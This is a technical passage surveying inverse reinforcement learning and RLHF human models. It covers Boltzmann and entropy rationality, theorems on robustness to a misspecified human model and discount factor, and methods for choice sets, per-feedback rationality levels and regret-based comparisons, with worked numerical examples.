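Any policy that gives every action some probability is Boltzmann-rational for some set of Q-values, which a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can calculate from the logarithms of the probabilities. Logarithms preserve order, so the learner always concludes that the most frequent actions are the best ones. It is therefore wrong about any human whose most frequent actions are not the best.

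The person's errors can otherwise take any form. For example, someone might pick the best of three actions 80 per cent of the time and each of the other two 10 per cent of the time, however bad they are. This person doesn't follow the Boltzmann formula for any β when the two worse actions differ in value, but the learner still finds the best action. The first condition probably matters less than the second. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat an action that never occurs as merely very unlikely.

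The second condition is stricter than it looks, because the Q-values assume the person will act optimally from then on. In the lobby with one exit on the left and three on the right, a person who follows the entropy model can go right most often even when the left exit is best.

Temptation can also break the condition. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefits, worth 30, come one step later. The person divides each reward by one plus the delay. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so they buy the membership. Once they are at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home. If the person doesn't foresee this and otherwise makes only occasional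 slips, a Boltzmann learner will infer that the best plan is to buy a membership and never use it, even though that is worse than never buying one.

### The Boltzmann model and the full ranking

Under the stronger standard, the Boltzmann model is robust only to an error in β. Potential shaping and redistribution don't change the differences between Q-values, so they don't change what a Boltzmann-rational person does. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) had already shown that no other changes to the reward function have this property. Scaling changes behaviour, but only as a different β would. So the only new human models the lemma produces from these three harmless changes are Boltzmann models with a different β.

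The true β may depend on the person's values, so people with more at stake can be more careful. But it has to be positive and the same in every state, which is a strong requirement. Suppose someone chooses a lunch and later a route home. The better lunch is worth 2 more than the alternative, and the better route is worth 1 more. The person is careless about lunch (β = 0.5) and careful about driving (β = 2), so the odds of choosing the better option are e for lunch and e² for the route. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers that the better lunch is worth only 1 more and the better route 2 more. It identifies the better option in each choice, but if the person can have only one of the two improvements, it picks the better route even though the better lunch is worth more.

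Inference from a single choice can also go wrong. Suppose three actions are worth 3, 1.4 and 0, and a person takes them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 infers that the gap between two actions' rewards is the logarithm of the ratio of the actions' probabilities. Only the gaps matter, so the table lists the worst action's inferred reward as 0.

| Option | Probability | True reward | Inferred reward |
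| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best action | 0.6 | 3 | 1.79 |
| Middle action | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.10 |
| Worst action | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Even mix of best and worst | – | 1.5 | 0.90 |

The learner puts the three actions in the right order, but it ranks the middle action above the even mix when the mix is better. A different β wouldn't fix this, because it would multiply all the inferred rewards by the same number.

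The person in this example is close to Boltzmann-rational. A Boltzmann-rational person with the same rewards and the same odds of choosing the best action over the worst would take the best, middle and worst actions with probabilities of about 0.64, 0.25 and 0.11. The wrong ranking comes from a difference of five percentage points in how often the person takes the middle action.

The mistake matters when a machine has to take risks for the person. Under the true rewards, a gamble between the best and worst outcomes is better than the middle outcome if the chance of the best is above 47 per cent. The learner requires a 61 per cent chance, so when offered 60 per cent, it turns down a gamble with an expected reward of 1.8 and takes a guaranteed 1.4.

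### The entropy model

The entropy model gives a similar result under the stronger standard. Shaping adds the same constant to the expected reward of every policy, and redistribution adds nothing. Scaling the rewards by c has the same effect as dividing the weight on entropy (1/β) by c. The full ranking therefore stays correct only if the model's error is in that weight.

Skalse and Abate found no simple description of the errors the entropy model tolerates under the weaker standard. In a single choice, the entropy and Boltzmann models are identical, so they tolerate the same errors. Over several steps they can differ, and an entropy learner can get even the best action wrong for a Boltzmann-rational person. Suppose the left exit in the lobby is worth 1 and the three right-hand exits are worth 1.3 each. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person goes right 57 per cent of the time. An entropy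 learner predicts 75 per cent if all four exits are equally good, so it infers that the right-hand exits are worth only about 0.2 each and sends the person left.

Both soft models tolerate an error of scale for a general reason. Suppose a model's predictions change continuously with the rewards but don't depend on their scale. Shrinking any reward function towards zero then leaves the predicted policy unchanged, so by continuity that policy must be the one predicted for zero reward. The model would predict the same behaviour from everyone, whatever they valued. Skalse and Abate therefore expect other continuous models to depend on scale too, and so to tolerate errors that only rescale the rewards.

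### Assuming less about people

These results let a designer leave part of the human policy open. The designer can run a Boltzmann algorithm without believing that people are Boltzmann-rational, and rely only on the conclusions that hold for a wider class of people. The lemma works for any standard of equivalence, including ones between Skalse and Abate's two. For a single choice, it gives:

| What the machine needs to know | What the designer has to assume, if every action sometimes occurs |
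| --- | --- |
| Which actions are best | The person takes the best actions most often |
| The order of all the actions | The person takes better actions more often, and equally good ones equally often |
| Which gambles between actions are worth taking | The person is Boltzmann-rational, with any positive β |

The assumption in the first row is enough only while the best action remains available. Someone who takes the best action 60 per cent of the time, the middle one 10 per cent and the worst 30 per cent satisfies it. If the best action becomes unavailable, a machine that relies on the inferred rewards picks the worst.

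Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that when people are still learning what they like, identifying the best option again requires a weaker assumption than recovering the rewards.

Even the assumption in the first row is open to doubt. It is reasonable for people whose mistakes are mostly slips, but it excludes Bob, the smoker who would turn down a cure, if smoking is a mistake for him. It also excludes the anti-rational person, a possibility that no amount of behaviour can rule out. So the assumption is still normative, though it requires far fewer judgements than a complete human model.

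Skalse and Abate prove that whenever a wrong human model leads to an equivalent reward function, the correct model would have too, so a designer can't overcome the correct model's limits by choosing a wrong one. For example, if a person takes the middle and worst actions equally often regardless of their value, no human model can recover the order of those two from the person's choices. Milli and Dragan's example doesn't contradict this result, because it depends on the learner's prior, which has no such effect when the learner sees the whole policy.

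### What the theorems leave out

Real learners see a limited number of choices. In the three-action example, after ten choices there is still an 11 per cent chance that the person has taken the middle action more often than the best one. The theorems also assume that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the machine uses the reward function in the same environment where it learned it. The starting state can change without harm, but neither soft model tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, except in trivial cases.

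Skalse and Abate state that their positive results carry over when the designer restricts the possible reward functions, for example to sums of known features. But if the restriction limits the size of rewards, a wrong β can make the inferred values wrong. Suppose the true rewards are 1, 0.6 and 0, the person has β = 2, and the learner assumes β = 1 and allows only rewards between 0 and 1. Rewards of 2, 1.2 and 0 would explain the behaviour, but they exceed the limit, and the best fit within it is 1, 0.39 and 0. The learner therefore ranks an even mix of the best and worst actions above the middle one, although the true rewards put it below. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes the necessary condition that the rescaled reward stay within the learner's size limit.

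The definition of robustness also treats all failures alike. In the three-action example, the learner is wrong only about gambles with a 47 to 61 per cent chance of the best outcome, yet this counts as a failure just as a complete reversal of the person's preferences would. Even a harmless mistake can count as a failure. If someone likes tea and coffee equally but takes tea slightly more often, a Boltzmann learner infers that tea is better and so fails the weaker standard, although a machine that always served this person tea would do them no harm. Skalse regards this all-or-nothing treatment as the main limitation of the analysis, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces it with a measure of distance between reward functions.

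## Whether small errors in the human model cause small errors in values

A designer who can't remove every error from the human model needs to know whether a slightly wrong model leads to only slightly wrong values. If it does, improving the model should improve the inferred values. Hong and colleagues proved one discouraging theorem and one encouraging theorem about this in 2022, and Skalse and Abate proved several discouraging ones in 2024.

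Hong and colleagues measure the error in the human model by its KL divergence from the person's real policy. To calculate this, they divide each choice's real probability by the probability the model gives it, take the logarithm of that ratio, and average over the person's choices. If someone picks A over B 60 per cent of the time and the model predicts 50 per cent, the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02. The learner infers the values θ that make the data most probable under its model, and the error in the values is the squared distance between this θ and the true one.

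### A harmless quirk in the wrong place

The discouraging theorem applies to continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any human model, any data and any limit on the KL divergence, however small, there is a human policy that stays within that limit of the model in every state and for every θ. The observed actions are this policy's most likely ones, yet the squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible.

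Suppose a person sets a dial between 0 and 1, and likes either low settings (θ = 0) or high ones (θ = 1). The learner's model gives a setting a the probability density 2(1 − a) if θ = 0 and 2a if θ = 1. This person likes low settings and follows the model for θ = 0, except in a band one millionth wide around 0.9, where their density is 3. This makes 0.9 their most likely setting, although they land in the band only about three times in a million. The learner sees one setting, 0.9, where the model's densities are 0.2 for θ = 0 and 1.8 for θ = 1, so it infers θ = 1. The KL divergence of the person's policy from the model is only about 0.000005, but the learner infers the opposite of what the person likes.

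Hong and colleagues prove the theorem in the same way. For only one value of θ, they add a narrow spike to the true policy around each observed action. The spikes make that θ the best explanation of the data under the true policy, and they can be narrow enough to keep the divergence below any limit. The proof works for any θ, so the chosen value can be far from the one the learner infers.

They consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to occur exactly where the observations fall. The dial example supports this view, since nearly all further settings would come from outside the band, and after twenty or so the learner would very probably infer θ = 0.

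### A bound on the average error

The encouraging theorem averages over the data the person would really produce. It assumes that the policies are strongly log-concave in θ, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, bends downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × expected KL divergence

The divergence here covers only the person's true θ and the states they visit. With unlimited data, the bound follows in three steps:

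1. The learner picks the θ with the highest average log-probability under its model. Because of the curvature, the true θ scores lower by at least c/2 times the squared distance between the two.
2. No model can give the person's choices a higher average log-probability than the person's real policy does.
3. The shortfall in step 1 is therefore at most the gap between the real policy and the learner's model at the true θ. That gap is the KL divergence.

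Hong and colleagues' proof is longer, and one of its steps doesn't hold in general, because it treats an average that can be negative as a KL divergence, which is never negative. The shorter argument avoids that step. It also requires only the learner's model to be log-concave, and a designer can check that without knowing anything about real people.

The bound gets looser as c shrinks. In a choice between A and B with β = 1, where θ is how much more A is worth, the curvature is p(1 − p), with p the chance of picking A. The curvature falls from 0.25 when the person is indifferent to about 0.0066 at θ = 5, which makes the bound 38 times looser.

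Log-concavity fails when an action can become less attractive as θ rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give the example of a small grid where going up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is best only when θ is below 4 or above 6. They don't establish how common such cases are, and they warn that someone who relied on the bound where it fails could make catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

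They also bound the divergence for two particular errors. If the person has false beliefs about what actions do, it is at most

2 × |A| × R_max × Δ ÷ (1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and Δ is the largest total error in the believed probabilities of the next state. If the person discounts at γ* and the learner assumes γ, it is at most

2 × |A| × R_max × |γ − γ*| ÷ ((1 − γ)(1 − γ*))

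Both results come from tracking the error through the soft Bellman equations, where it builds up over future steps. They show that the divergence shrinks in proportion to the error, but the constants are very loose. For the office worker with γ* = 0.91, an assumed γ of 0.90 and rewards of at most 5, the bound is about 22, while the actual divergence in the choice between desk and café is about 0.0002.

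### Gridworlds and Lunar Lander

Hong and colleagues then tested how reward error grows with model error. In three grids of 8 by 4 squares, simulated people could head for a goal worth θ = 3, stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, or fall into lava. Moves went astray 30 per cent of the time. Some people underestimated that risk and others discounted the future too steeply, but the learner assumed they made neither mistake. In all three grids, a small divergence between the learner's model and the person's behaviour went with a small error in θ, and that error grew no faster than in proportion to the divergence.

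The pattern was the same in a version of Lunar Lander with continuous actions, where θ was the position of the landing pad. The simulated pilots either misjudged their thrusters or hadn't finished learning to fly.

Hong and colleagues recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander with a simpler set of controls. The players tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human policy. The learner's model of the human mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. As the human policy's share of the mixture rose, the error in the inferred pad position fell, with no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the inferred position.

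This evidence is encouraging but limited. The imitation program produced both the data and the correct model, so the learner's model could become exactly right, which is impossible for a model of a real person. The learner also had to infer only one number, within known limits.

### Measuring distance by how values rank policies

Skalse and Abate object to measuring the error by the distance between parameters. Suppose A is worth 0.01 more than B to someone. A learner that infers A is worth 0.01 less than B is off by only 0.02 but gets every choice between them wrong, while a learner that infers A is worth 1 more than B is off by 0.99 and gets every choice right.

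They use a measure called a STARC metric instead, which compares two reward functions in three steps:

1. Replace each reward function with the smallest one that potential shaping and redistribution over next states can turn it into (the one with the lowest sum of squares).
2. Divide each result by its size, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Take half the distance between the two.

The distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A function that is indifferent between all policies is at a distance of 0.5 from any function that isn't. In the example where a Boltzmann learner inferred values of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 for the three actions worth 3, 1.4 and 0, the distance is only about 0.08.

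The distance also limits how much a machine can lose by switching to a policy that looks better under the inferred rewards. The true loss, as a share of the range between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. For at least one such switch, the true loss is also at least a smaller constant times the distance, so a large distance always means that acting on the inferred rewards could do real damage.

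Skalse and Abate use this measure to extend their exact lemma. A Boltzmann or entropy learner infers rewards within a distance ε of the person's true rewards exactly when the person behaves as the learner's model predicts for some rewards within ε of the true ones.

### Small perturbations

Under the Boltzmann and entropy models, a person can behave almost as the model predicts and still fail to meet this condition. Skalse and Abate prove that all such people meet it exactly when, under the model, reward functions that are far apart always lead to policies that are far apart. They also prove that no continuous model has this property, and both of these models are continuous.

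Suppose A is worth 0.02 more than B to one person and 0.02 less to another. With β = 1, the first picks A 50.5 per cent of the time and the second 49.5 per cent. An error of one percentage point in the model is enough to mistake one person's values for the other's, even though the STARC distance between their reward functions is 1.

The same problem arises with large rewards, because A could be worth 10.02 and B worth 10, or the reverse. The theorem holds whenever the learner has to consider every reward function of some fixed size. A lower limit on the differences that affect choices does help. If the designer knows that one option is better by at least 1, the person picks it at least 73 per cent of the time, and an error of a few percentage points can't reverse the ranking.

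A person who gains only 0.02 from A also loses only 0.02 when a machine gives them B, so a distance of 1 seems harsh. It can be defended because choices can't separate β from the size of the rewards, so this person may care a great deal and choose very carelessly.

### A discount factor of 0.91 instead of 0.90

The same paper shows that the discount factor can be just as sensitive. Suppose the office worker discounts at 0.91 and the learner assumes 0.90. The desk lunch is worth 2. Potential shaping of size 1,000 adds 1,000 to the reward of everything done at the café and subtracts 0.91 × 1,000 = 910 from the walk:

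| | Without shaping | With shaping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for walking to the café | −1 | −911 |
| Reward for eating there | 5 | 1,005 |
| Reward for leaving hungry | 0 | 1,000 |
| Value of the trip at 0.91 | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| Value of the trip at 0.90 | 3.5 | −6.5 |

At a discount factor of 0.91, the shaping cancels, so the worker behaves the same way in both columns. At 0.90, the shaping terms add up to −910 + 900 = −10. A Boltzmann learner with the right β infers that the trip is better than the desk by 1.55. If the second column is the true one, the trip is worse than the desk by 8.5 at the learner's discount factor.

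Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen for any two different discount factors, however close, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. A STARC distance below 0.5 then cannot be guaranteed. The result applies to any human model that shaping leaves unchanged, including the optimal, Boltzmann and entropy models.

The ranking in the example reverses only if the shaping is large. It must exceed 150 when the discount factors differ by 0.01, and 1,545 when they differ by 0.001. No one values lunch at a thousand times the difference between eating and going hungry, so a reversal is unlikely for this worker.

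Whether the error does harm also depends on which discount factor is the right one for judging the outcome. If the machine plans at 0.90 with the rewards it inferred at 0.90, it sends the worker to the café, which is what the worker wants at 0.91. The two errors cancel as long as the environment stays the same. The machine does harm if 0.90 is the right discount factor and the worker is slightly too patient. It can also do harm if it later switches to 0.91, because the inferred rewards may contain shaping that cancels only at 0.90.

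Errors about the dynamics work in a similar way. Suppose the café has a queue half the time, and the walk is worth 999 without a queue and −1,001 with one, for an average of −1. If the learner puts the chance of a queue at 49 per cent, the same rewards give an average of 19. Skalse and Abate also give an example without huge rewards, though the learner's error in it is not small. A person moves around a slippery grid, and the learner thinks the floor isn't slippery. A step to the right goes straight or along either diagonal with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each of these moves has the same average as a reward of −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. On a floor that isn't slippery, the best direction under one of these reward functions is the opposite of the best direction under the other.

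### Why both sets of results can be true

Hong and colleagues' bound and Skalse and Abate's theorems answer different questions:

| | Hong and colleagues' bound | Skalse and Abate's theorems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases covered | Average over the person's data, at the true θ | Every possible reward function |
| Distance between values | Squared difference in parameters | Difference in how they rank policies |
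| Best explanation of the data | Only one | Usually many |
| Possible rewards | Bounded | Unlimited, or all of a fixed size |

The person who prefers A by 0.02 satisfies both. Mistaking this person for someone who prefers B by 0.02 is a parameter error of only 0.04, so the bound holds, but the mistake reverses the ranking of A and B.

The discount example doesn't violate the bound either. Adding more shaping at the learner's own discount factor doesn't change the behaviour its model predicts, so the log-probabilities are flat in that direction. The curvature c is therefore zero, and the bound sets no limit. If the designer rules out such shaping by fixing some of the rewards, c can be positive, but Hong and colleagues' limit on the divergence still contains R_max, so rewards in the thousands make it thousands of times weaker.

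Skalse and Abate criticise the assumption that there is a single best explanation, which they say most real problems violate. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) makes the same point about every model of behaviour. Skalse and Abate also call strong log-concavity an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined.

Hong and colleagues concede that uniqueness is a strong assumption, but they treat ambiguity as a separate problem from a wrong human model. They measure error by parameter distance because some environments magnify any small difference in rewards, which rules out a general bound on the machine's performance. They also caution that their own discouraging result relies on a construction designed to defeat the learner, which may never occur in practice. The same objection applies to the later 2024 theorems.

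Skalse and Abate accept part of this. Under their definition, a single bad pair of reward functions is enough for failure, even if the model works for most others. They suggest restricting the learner to a set of likely rewards. If that set has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true reward, any guarantee that holds within the set holds with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

In the lunch example, such a restriction greatly reduces the effect of the error. Suppose the learner knows that eating at the desk is worth 2 and that leaving the café hungry is worth 0. It assumes 0.90 instead of 0.91 and works backwards from the worker's choices. It correctly infers that the meal is worth 5, and it puts the walk at −0.95 instead of −1. Without the restriction, the same error could have reversed the ranking. Rawat and Rust mention a looser condition from 2026. The reward is also unique if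 the learner knows some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state.

So small errors in the human model are dangerous mainly when the observed behaviour is almost the only constraint on the rewards. The danger is near its greatest for a learner that may assign any reward to any transition, and near its least in Hong and colleagues' experiments, which had only one unknown, with a bounded range.

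### Demonstrators who are slightly off

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound between these extremes. Its learner chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task, and then has to do well in all of them. The rewards are weighted sums of known features, with limits on the weights. If the expert departs slightly from the entropy model, then, up to constant factors,

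learner's loss ≤ error from limited data + expert's own loss

Both losses are shortfalls in the true rewards, which include the entropy model's bonus for unpredictability. More demonstrations reduce the error from limited data but not the expert's own loss. If the expert's β differs from the assumed one, that loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so a 10 per cent error causes a loss of at most 0.01 times a constant, and a 20 per cent error at most 0.04 times the same constant. By Skalse and Abate's measure, a wrong β causes no loss.

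The bound rests on the assumption that a single reward function, close to the true one, explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. This covers someone who is slightly mistaken about the goal. It doesn't exactly cover the worker with the wrong discount factor, because the walk seems to be worth −0.95 when the café is open and −1 when it is closed, so no single reward function fits both exactly. It also doesn't cover the driver who decides at the start what to notice, because no reward function reproduces the driver's linked choices.

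Choosing the environments also reduces the ambiguity that Hong and colleagues set aside. In an experiment with random mazes, a learner that picked the most informative mazes did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that cycled through the mazes did with 100. The simulated experts followed the assumed model, so the experiment doesn't test the bound for imperfect experts.

### Methods meant to tolerate a wrong model

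Skalse and Abate conclude that designers should use IRL cautiously, check the rewards it produces, and combine it with other sources of data. They also call for algorithms that tolerate misspecification and cite one that Viano and colleagues designed in 2021 for learners with the wrong dynamics.

Another approach is to plan for the worst case. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider every reward function consistent with the feedback and choose the option with the best worst-case result. If the café meal could be worth anything from 2 to 6 and γ is 0.9, the trip is worth between 0.8 and 4.4, so a machine that compares worst cases keeps the worker at the desk, which is worth 2 for certain. This protects people against ambiguity, but not necessarily against a wrong human model. If the model wrongly rules out values below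 4, the machine sends the worker to the café even when the meal is worth only 2.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) drops the explicit human model. Its method learns to predict rewards directly from behaviour, however far from optimal, by training on examples labelled with the rewards behind them. The paper justifies this partly by saying that a wrong model almost always produces wrong rewards. That is too strong if only the best actions are needed, since many errors in the Boltzmann model don't change which actions come out as best. The method also needs training data from people whose rewards are already known and who make mistakes in much the same way as the person it will later serve.

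## Human models in learning from comparisons and other feedback

People who train language models usually learn what users want by showing someone two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, rather than by watching how people act. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard process, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fine-tune a model on example answers, collect people's choices between pairs of its answers, and fit a reward model to those choices. They then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model without moving too far from the fine-tuned model. Fitting the reward model requires a human model, and many developers use the same one.

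### The Boltzmann formula with two options

When there are only two options, the Boltzmann formula simplifies to

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (reward of A − reward of B)))

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper on ranking things from paired comparisons. With β = 1, it implies that people prefer an answer that is better by 2 about 88 per cent of the time. Training a reward model applies the formula in reverse. If 88 people in 100 prefer A, the estimated gap is ln(88/12), or about 2. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, adjusts the language model directly, without a reward model. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) points out that DPO still uses the same formula.

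This is a fixed human policy, and developers can check its predictions. If 73 per cent of people prefer A to B and 73 per cent prefer B to C, the odds multiply, so 88 per cent should prefer A to C. If only 80 per cent do, no set of rewards fits all three results.

The formula also describes a literal human, who reports a preference without trying to teach the system. Real annotators sometimes do try to teach it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people who believed they were training a system overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to have.

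### Other feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the Boltzmann formula to many other kinds of feedback. The designer states which options the person had and which robot behaviour each option stands for. Then

P(choice) is proportional to exp(β × expected reward of the behaviour it stands for)

| Feedback | The person's options | What the choice stands for |
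| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison | The two behaviours shown | The chosen behaviour |
| Demonstration | Everything they could have demonstrated | The demonstrated behaviour |
| Correction | Every push they could have given the robot | The robot's path, bent smoothly to follow the push |
| Off switch | Press it or do nothing | Stopping here, or carrying on as planned |
| Instruction | Everything they could have said | Any behaviour that fits the words |
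| Reward or punishment | Either one | What the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |

Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug. It thinks crossing is equally likely to be worth −3 or 1 to its owner, and stopping is worth 0. With β = 1, the owner would press the off switch 95 per cent of the time in the first case and 27 per cent in the second. A press therefore raises the probability that crossing is bad from 50 to 78 per cent. Doing nothing is also a choice, and lowers it to 6 per cent. (The off-switch game asks whether a robot should allow the press, while this calculation uses the press as evidence.)

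The options the person didn't choose matter as much as the one they did. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so.

Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann formula with the principle of maximum entropy. Of all the probability distributions over the options that fall short of the best option by a given amount on average, the formula gives the most spread out. The robot combines several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, and each kind of feedback can have its own β.

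### Options the person didn't have

The designer often has to guess what the options were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more.

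Freedman and colleagues tested five kinds of error on small grids with lava and a goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best path on their own list of options, and the robot interpreted it using a different list. The table shows how much less reward the robot earned than a robot with the right list, averaged over 24 trials of each kind of error.

| Was the best option available to the person? | Robot's list compared with the person's | Average loss |
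| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors didn't change what the robot did. The losses in the first two rows cancel exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the person would make the same choice from either of two lists, and the robot is equally likely to mistake either list for the other, then the loss from one mistake equals the gain from the other and the average loss is zero. The losses need not cancel if the designer's lists are always wrong in the same direction.

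The last row includes a case in which the robot lost 24.7. In such cases, the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list. Suppose a person can take a path through five squares of lava or one through six, and takes the first. The robot thinks the available paths went through five, two and one squares of lava. At first, it considers it equally likely that every square is worth −1 to the person and that every square is worth 1. With β = 1, the robot concludes that the probability that the person dislikes lava is 1.4 per cent, whereas with the right list it would conclude that it is 73 per cent.

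Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should list too many options rather than too few, since this makes the last row less likely. In the lava example, adding the six-square path to the robot's list raises the probability only to 5 per cent, so a robot with a long list can still conclude the opposite of the truth. The peanut robot's list was also too long. In another test, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot's list included one that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. The robot lost 0.67 because of that extra path.

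### A different β for each kind of feedback

Designers also have to choose β, and they often use the same value for every type of feedback. This is doubtful when some types are harder to give than others. For example, steering a robot arm with a joystick takes much more skill than picking the better of two videos.

A wrong β merely rescales the inferred rewards if the learner sees one kind of choice, has unlimited data and considers rewards of any size. When the learner combines different kinds of feedback, it also needs to know how reliable they are relative to each other. Suppose going around the rug is equally likely to be better than crossing it by 1 or worse by 1. Someone steers the robot across the rug, then says in a comparison that going around is better. If the robot uses β = 1 for both, the two pieces of evidence cancel. If it uses 0.5 for the clumsy steering and 2 for the comparison,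 it infers an 82 per cent probability that going around is better.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) estimate β by asking people to give feedback for a reward function that the robot already knows. With simulated Boltzmann-rational people, this estimate worked almost as well as the true β, and much better than assuming β = 1 when those people were very unreliable.

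Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose someone picks an option whose true reward is 1 lower than the alternative's. Under the true rewards, a learner with β = 0.5 gives that choice a probability of 38 per cent, while a learner with β = 5 gives it 0.7 per cent and so nearly rules out the true rewards. Underestimating β slows the learner down, but if the person never errs, the true rewards remain among the best explanations of a choice, whatever β the learner assumes.

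Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people who made systematic errors. Fitting β reduced the losses when these people were short-sighted or cared mainly about the most intense moments, but not when they were optimists. The best β for an optimist varied a lot between reward functions, so a value fitted on known rewards didn't work well for new ones. A Boltzmann policy matched extremely short-sighted people closely, but their reward function was still hard to infer because many reward functions explained their behaviour about equally well.

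The value of β also affects what feedback a robot should ask for. Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were the best feedback at first, when the robot had little information, and that comparisons were better for refining its estimate afterwards. Ghosal and colleagues later found that comparisons can be more informative from the start if people are unreliable. An unreliable demonstrator may produce any of many behaviours, most of which reveal little, whereas for a comparison the robot can choose two options that differ in a useful way.

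They tested the method on only seven people, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β helped with demonstrations but made no difference to comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot chose which kind of feedback to ask for. A designer can use this method only where people can reliably act on a reward function that someone else gives them.

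### A lower β for suspicious answers

One kind of feedback can also vary in quality from one question to the next. In a famous psychology experiment, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most chose the second, which can't be more likely than the first. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose lowering β for answers like this one. A language model acts as judge and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the person's choice. Then

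β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k × (threshold − D)))

where k sets how sharply β falls. With k = 10 and a threshold of 0.5, for example, β is 0.98 if D is 0.1 and 0.02 if D is 0.9.

Suppose three people choose the biased answer and one chooses the correct one. Under any fixed positive β, the reward model scores the biased answer higher because more people chose it. With the variable β, if the two answers start with equal scores, each choice affects the scores roughly in proportion to its β. The three choices of the biased answer, each with β = 0.02, together have much less effect than the one choice of the correct answer, with β = 0.98, so the correct answer scores higher.

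Horter and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 questions designed to trigger biases. The simulated annotators preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A language model gave the correct answer 42.4 per cent of the time before this training, 67.6 per cent after training with the variable β, and 1.8 per cent after training with β = 1. When the annotators preferred each answer half the time, the trained model was correct 82.7 per cent of the time with the variable β and 47.9 per cent with β = 1.

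Most of this improvement depends on the judge's accuracy. The variable β raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, but by at most one point for the four types on which it was right less than 55 per cent of the time. The judge also needed a small set of labelled examples to correct its answers on types of bias that it consistently got backwards.

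The method is better understood as a way of weighting evidence than as a human model. Since β depends on the answer the person chose, the probabilities of the two possible answers don't add up to 1. The method also relies on a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because the judge decides which choices count as mistakes. This assumption is easy to defend for questions with a correct answer, like all those in this test. Questions of taste have no correct answer to check the judge against, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism.

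### Total reward or regret

When people compare behaviour that takes many steps, they usually see two short clips. The usual assumption is that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward. In 2022 Knox and colleagues proposed that people compare regret instead, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones:

regret = sum over steps of (value of the state if one acts optimally − Q* of the action taken)

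Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a driving game. Each move costs 1, a coin is worth 1, and reaching the goal is worth 50. Suppose a car is six moves from the goal. In one clip it drives three moves towards the goal, and in the other it drives three moves away and collects a coin. With β = 1:

| | Towards the goal | Away, with a coin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total reward in the clip | −3 | −2 |
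| Most it can still earn afterwards | 47 | 41 |
| Regret | 0 | 5 |
| Share preferring it, if people compare total reward | 27% | 73% |
| Share preferring it, if people compare regret | 99.3% | 0.7% |

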